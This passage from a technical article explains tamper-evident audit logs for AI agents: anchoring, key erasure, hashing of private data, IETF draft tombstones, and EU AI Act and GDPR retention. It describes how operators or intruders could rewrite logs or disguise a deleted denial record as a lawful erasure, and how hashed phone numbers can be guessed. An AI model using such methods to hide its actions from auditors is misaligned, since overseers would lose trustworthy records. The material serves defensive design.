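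Most of the tests used synthetic records on one computer. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real sessions of the coding agent SWE-agent. In that replay, the full system added only about 14 microseconds per event because the real records had fewer fields. The researchers didn't test signed digests or timestamp authorities, so the results can't show that a blockchain performs better than those alternatives.

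### The window between anchors

An anchor protects only the records that existed when the company created the anchor. Suppose the support agent's company sends its latest root to a witness every hour. The denial happens at 10:42:07 and the approval at 10:44:52. Until 11:00, someone who controls the log can remove both records and rebuild the chain. The 11:00 anchor will then match the false version and make it look more trustworthy.

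More frequent anchors shorten this window. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the trade-off for a low-cost blockchain and an agent that produces one record a second:

| Records per anchor | Window | Cost per 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

Agents don't produce records at such an even pace. At 40,000 records a day, the support agent's company averages 100 records about every three and a half minutes, but on a quiet night 100 records could take hours. The company should therefore anchor after a fixed number of records or a fixed time, whichever comes first. It can also anchor immediately after an important event, such as a denial, an override or a policy change.

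Erasing keys protects records in the window between anchors, mainly against an intruder who arrives after the records are written. An intruder who takes over at 10:50 can't forge the MAC on the 10:42 denial, even if the next anchor isn't due until 11:00. The company may still have the starting key, which would let it rewrite everything since 10:00, so anchors are the main protection against the company itself.

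Two levels of protection make sense for the support agent. A separate service run by the company stores the log position before every action, which leaves an intruder on the runtime's machine almost nothing to rewrite. An outside witness receives a root every minute, which limits what the company itself can rewrite. The agent could also wait for the witness before each action, but then a fault at the witness would stop the agent.

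The company may also delay its anchors to give itself more time to edit the log. The Flight Recorder keeps working when the blockchain is unavailable, so a long gap could mean a real outage or a deliberate delay. The witness should expect a message every minute, even if there are no new records, and should tell the auditor when one is missing, because the company could choose not to report it.

A mismatch with an anchor proves that something changed, but a 32-byte hash can't show what. To find out, the investigator needs another copy of the log, so it's worth keeping one in write-once storage even with good anchors. If both copies have the same number of records, their Merkle trees make the comparison quick. The investigator compares the hashes for each half of the log across the two copies, then repeats this within the half that differs until one record is left. Finding one edited record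 among a million takes about 20 steps.

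## Retention, privacy and legal duties

Keeping several copies of the log makes it harder to falsify, but also puts the customer's phone number in more places. Record 16 contains the whole email that the support agent proposed, and other records contain the customer's file and the courier's page. Some tools also return passwords or access keys. Someone who steals the log may therefore get customer data without breaking into the customer database.

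An investigator needs much of the same content, including the address and text in record 16.

### Redaction, hashes and encryption

| Method | What an investigator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redact before writing | Read whatever remains | The filter misses private data or removes evidence |
| Store only a hash | Check a copy found elsewhere | There may be no other copy, and outsiders can guess short values |
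| Encrypt the content and store it apart | Read it with the key | Someone may steal or lose the key |

Redaction means removing sensitive text before the runtime writes the record. It works well for passwords and access keys, because an investigator needs to know which key the agent used but not its value. It works badly for customer data, because a filter that looks for digits will miss a phone number spelled out in words, and a filter that removes email addresses would delete the most important fact in record 16.

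Storing only hashes, as Sharif's draft requires, keeps the email's text out of the log. If the email was sent, the investigator can rebuild the tool's arguments from the mail server's copy and compare their hash with the one in the log. But if the runtime denied the email and nobody released it, it never reached the mail server. Unless the company kept the text somewhere else, the hash shows only that there was an email.

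The Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uses the third method. It separates each event into a small record and a payload. The record has an identifier, a sequence number, a hash of the payload and a few plain details such as the tool's name and the time. The hash chain and Merkle tree cover only these records, and the encrypted payloads are in a separate store. An auditor can confirm that a record is in the anchored log without seeing its payload. With the payload's key, the auditor can also decrypt the payload and check it against the hash.

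This is the best choice for the support agent's customer data, but it requires changing the sample record of the denial, which has the recipient's address and the subject line in plain text. Both should move to the encrypted payload. The reason the operator types in record 19 should move there too, because operators will sometimes type a customer's name.

### Guessing a hashed phone number

An attacker can try to recover a hashed value without reversing the hash function, by hashing every plausible input and looking for a match. A British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them, and a modern graphics card can compute all their SHA-256 hashes in about a second. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can hash every address in a list from an old data breach and look for matches.

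An attacker can recover even a long text from its hash if the text has few enough possible versions. If the support agent's emails follow a template and the attacker knows everything except the phone number, there are only a billion possible emails to hash and compare. Sharif writes that the draft's content fingerprint, a hash of an action's full content, can't be reversed to recover the original. That is true of long, unpredictable text but not of a filled-in template.

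Adding a secret to the input prevents guessing, and there are two ways to do it:

```
Plain hash:         H("07700900123")
Keyed hash:         HMAC(secret key, "07700900123")
With random value:  H(random value, "07700900123")
```

HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash. With the same key, the same number always gives the same result, so an employee with the key can find every record about one customer. But anyone who steals the key can recover all the numbers by guessing. An outside auditor would need the key to check even one hash, and could then guess the other numbers.

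Including a fresh 128-bit random value in each hash gives a different result each time, even for the same phone number. The company can reveal the random value for one record without exposing any other record. The value has to be secret, so it belongs inside the encrypted payload. If the runtime wrote it next to the hash, an attacker could include it when hashing each guessed phone number.

The support agent can use both methods. A keyed hash of the customer number makes records searchable, and a random value protects the hash of each email. The runtime should choose one random value per proposed call and reuse it for every hash of that call's arguments. The hashes in records 17 and 19 then match if the operator approved the email unchanged and differ if somebody edited it.

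### Tombstones in the IETF draft

A customer may ask the company to erase their data, but changing an old record breaks the hash chain. Sharif's draft, like the March version, replaces the record with a tombstone, which keeps the original's identifier, time and link to the previous record but none of its content.

The tombstone conflicts with the draft's own chaining rule, under which each record stores a hash of the complete record before it. Suppose the company replaces record 17 with a tombstone (the hashes are only illustrative):

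```
Before:  H(record 17)    = e80d…    stored in record 18: e80d…
After:   H(tombstone 17) = 46b1…    stored in record 18: e80d…
```

The draft requires a verifier to flag any such mismatch as tampering, with no exception for tombstones. This conflicts with another section, where the tombstone stores the original record's hash in a field called `tombstone_hash` so that validators can accept the break.

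The chain verifies only if the company keeps the hash of the complete original record and the verifier uses that hash instead of the tombstone's own. The verifier then compares `e80d…` with `e80d…`, and the check succeeds.

But this check can't distinguish a lawful erasure from a cover-up. An operator who wants to hide the denial can replace record 17 with a tombstone, copy `e80d…` from record 18 and give the customer's request as the reason. Since no later hash covers the tombstone, the operator can also change its date. The session hash will still match, because it covers only the stored links between records, which don't change.

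The original signature doesn't help either, although the draft keeps it. The agent signed a hash of the record without the signature field, while `tombstone_hash` covers the record with that field. To check the signature, the company would also have to keep the hash that the agent signed.

A tombstone also removes too much. It sets the outcome to "success" and keeps only the original action type, so the denial would be recorded as a successful lifecycle event. If the company used one to meet the customer's request to erase a phone number, it would lose its evidence that the runtime had blocked the email.

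If a company uses tombstones, it should add an erasure record to the end of the log each time it erases a record. The erasure record should contain the erased record's identifier and hash, the tombstone's hash, and the signature of the person who approved the erasure. Later records and anchors protect the erasure record like any other, and a tombstone without a matching erasure record is suspicious.

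### Destroying keys instead of records

If the chained record contains no personal data, the company can erase the payload without changing the record. It can delete the encrypted text, or destroy the key so that any remaining copies are unreadable. Destroying the key also works for copies in write-once storage, which the company can't delete until the lock expires.

The Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, but derives all the keys from one master secret, by way of a key for each epoch:

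```
Key for epoch t:            K(t)    = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)
Key for event i in epoch t: k(t,i)  = HKDF(K(t), event i)
```

HKDF is a standard one-way function for deriving keys, so an auditor who receives the keys for three events can read those three but can't work out the epoch key or the keys for other events. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on cooperation. If a court orders the company to hand over an epoch key, whoever receives it can read the whole epoch.

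The same design complicates erasure. Deleting the key for record 16 is not enough, because anyone with the epoch key can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the company must destroy or re-encrypt the epoch key material. But anyone with the master secret can recreate the epoch key by the same formula, so the company must also replace the master secret. To erase one email from an epoch of 100 records, it would have to save the other 99 event keys and the keys of every other epoch, then destroy the epoch key and the master secret.

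Independent random keys are simpler when erasure requests are common. The support agent's runtime could create a 32-byte key for each record and keep it in a separate key store. At 40,000 records a day, the keys take up about 1.3 MB a day, or less than half a gigabyte a year. To erase a record's payload, the company deletes that record's key. The key store must not be in write-once storage, and its backups have to expire quickly because the company could restore a deleted key from them.

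Destroying a payload's encryption key leaves the payload's hash in the chain. In the Flight Recorder, this is a hash of the unencrypted text, so someone could still guess a phone number in a template email and check the guess against the hash. Including a random value in the payload prevents this, because destroying the key makes that value unreadable along with the text.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying keys may or may not satisfy privacy law, depending on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. In the running example, the session time and ticket number may be enough to identify the customer.

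### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and safety components of certain products covered by Annex I. A support agent that traces parcels is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides on loans could be.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the law requires |
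|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever builds the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires automatic logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

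*Article 19*, a summary by Baig and Kazmi from the privacy software company Securiti, describes the provider's duty to keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* describes the equivalent duty for deployers. Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

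These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system on the market before its new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's transparency duties, however, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cobalt.

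Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires tamper evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. An ordinary text file could therefore satisfy the logging duty, even if an administrator could edit it without leaving a trace. A company still needs hash chains and anchors to convince other people that its log is genuine.

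Sharif's draft is an unreliable guide to the law. The version dated 19 August, more than three weeks after the postponement took effect, still gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which contains no retention period.

### The GDPR and a retention schedule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the support agent's log even if the agent isn't high-risk. A company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The law sets no general fixed period, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it. These duties still apply to hashed or encrypted data as long as the company can link it to a person.

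A customer can ask the company to erase their data, and the company normally has one month to respond. It can refuse for some data, including data it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. If the customer is disputing the courier email, the company can probably keep that email until the dispute ends. It couldn't use that dispute to justify keeping every other customer's emails.

For high-risk systems, datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others. One period for the whole log is simple, but it keeps private text for as long as the rulings. The support agent's company could use several:

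| Data | Example period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and the model's reasoning | 30 days | Investigating recent incidents |
| Encrypted emails and tool results | 6 months | Answering late complaints |
| Rulings, approvals and flag changes, without private text | 2 years | Finding patterns and settling disputes |
| Anything connected with an open case | Until the case closes | Evidence |

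These periods are only examples. In a high-risk system, the prompts might count as part of the automatic log, which would make 30 days too short. Any write-once lock should end when the retention period does, so that the company can delete the records on time.

When the oldest records expire, the company can delete them together and keep the hash of the last deleted record. The verifier then starts from that hash instead of the beginning of the log. An outside witness should already have the same hash, so that nobody can delete inconvenient records early and claim the deletion was routine.

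### International and US standards

The standard ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, is nearly finished. ISO, the international standards body, lists it as "under publication". Sharif's draft wrongly describes it as a standard for AI life-cycle processes.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of the standard. That draft covers logging during normal operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention. It sets no fixed schema, so adopting it wouldn't make two companies' records compatible. Under the draft, companies should store long term only the logs that legal or regulatory purposes require.

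Following the ISO standard won't by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that a European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect the technical work to the law. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. In June 2026, the draft was still at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it.

In the United States, NIST has called for tamper-resistant agent logs as part of its work on identifying and authorising AI agents. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, but a contract or a regulator can make it binding. A company that needs tamper evidence should therefore require it in its contracts instead of waiting for a standard.

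### Who may read the log

Most people who use the log don't need its private text. A supervisor can count overrides from the rulings alone, and an engineer can find a failed tool call without reading the email. The company can give these people the chained records and reserve the payload keys for investigators.

The key store is a good place to control and record reading, because nobody can read a payload without it:

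1. The investigator requests specific records and gives a case number.
2. The key store checks that the investigator is assigned to the case.
3. It writes the person, the records, the case number and the time to a separate access log.
4. It releases only the keys for those records.

If the key store can't write to the access log, it should refuse the request. A request for thousands of keys should need a second person's approval, since someone could be using the audit trail to copy the customer database. The access log should have a different administrator from the audit trail, and it doesn't need to contain private text. It can't record what happens after decryption. An investigator can photograph the screen or paste a decrypted email into a report, so case files need their own access rules and deletion dates.

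Permission to destroy keys should be separate from permission to read. Otherwise, the operator who approved the courier email could erase record 16 and present the erasure as a customer's request. Two people should approve each erasure, and the key store should block deletion of keys for an open case.

Outside auditors also need access to the log. According to VDE, the draft ISO standard permits access only if the recipient has the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage and deletion. The company should therefore give an auditor the keys for the disputed events and agree on a deletion date, instead of exporting the whole log.

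### When the model provider deletes its copies first

The model supplier may keep its own copies of prompts and replies, which are useful for checking the runtime's log. But it may delete them long before the company running the support agent deletes its records. If the supplier keeps copies for 30 days and a customer complains on day 45, the company still has its own log but can no longer check whether the runtime left out one of the model's replies.

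Article 26 is unlikely to close this gap, because it covers only logs under the deployer's control. Longer retention by the supplier would help investigations but leave more customer data outside the company. Some customers arrange for the supplier to keep nothing, which protects privacy but removes the second record.

The support agent's company should compare its log with the supplier's copies every day, while both exist, and write the result to the audit trail. It can then delete the duplicate text and still have evidence that the two records matched. If they don't match, or a serious incident occurs, the company should save the relevant copies immediately and ask the supplier to suspend deletion. A proxy that records traffic between the runtime and the model is a useful alternative, because the company can decide how long to keep those records.

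Local tools can cause the same problem. Claude Code's transcripts and OpenClaw's audit ledger both expire after 30 days by default, well short of six months. A company that relies on either should change the setting where possible or export the records before they expire.
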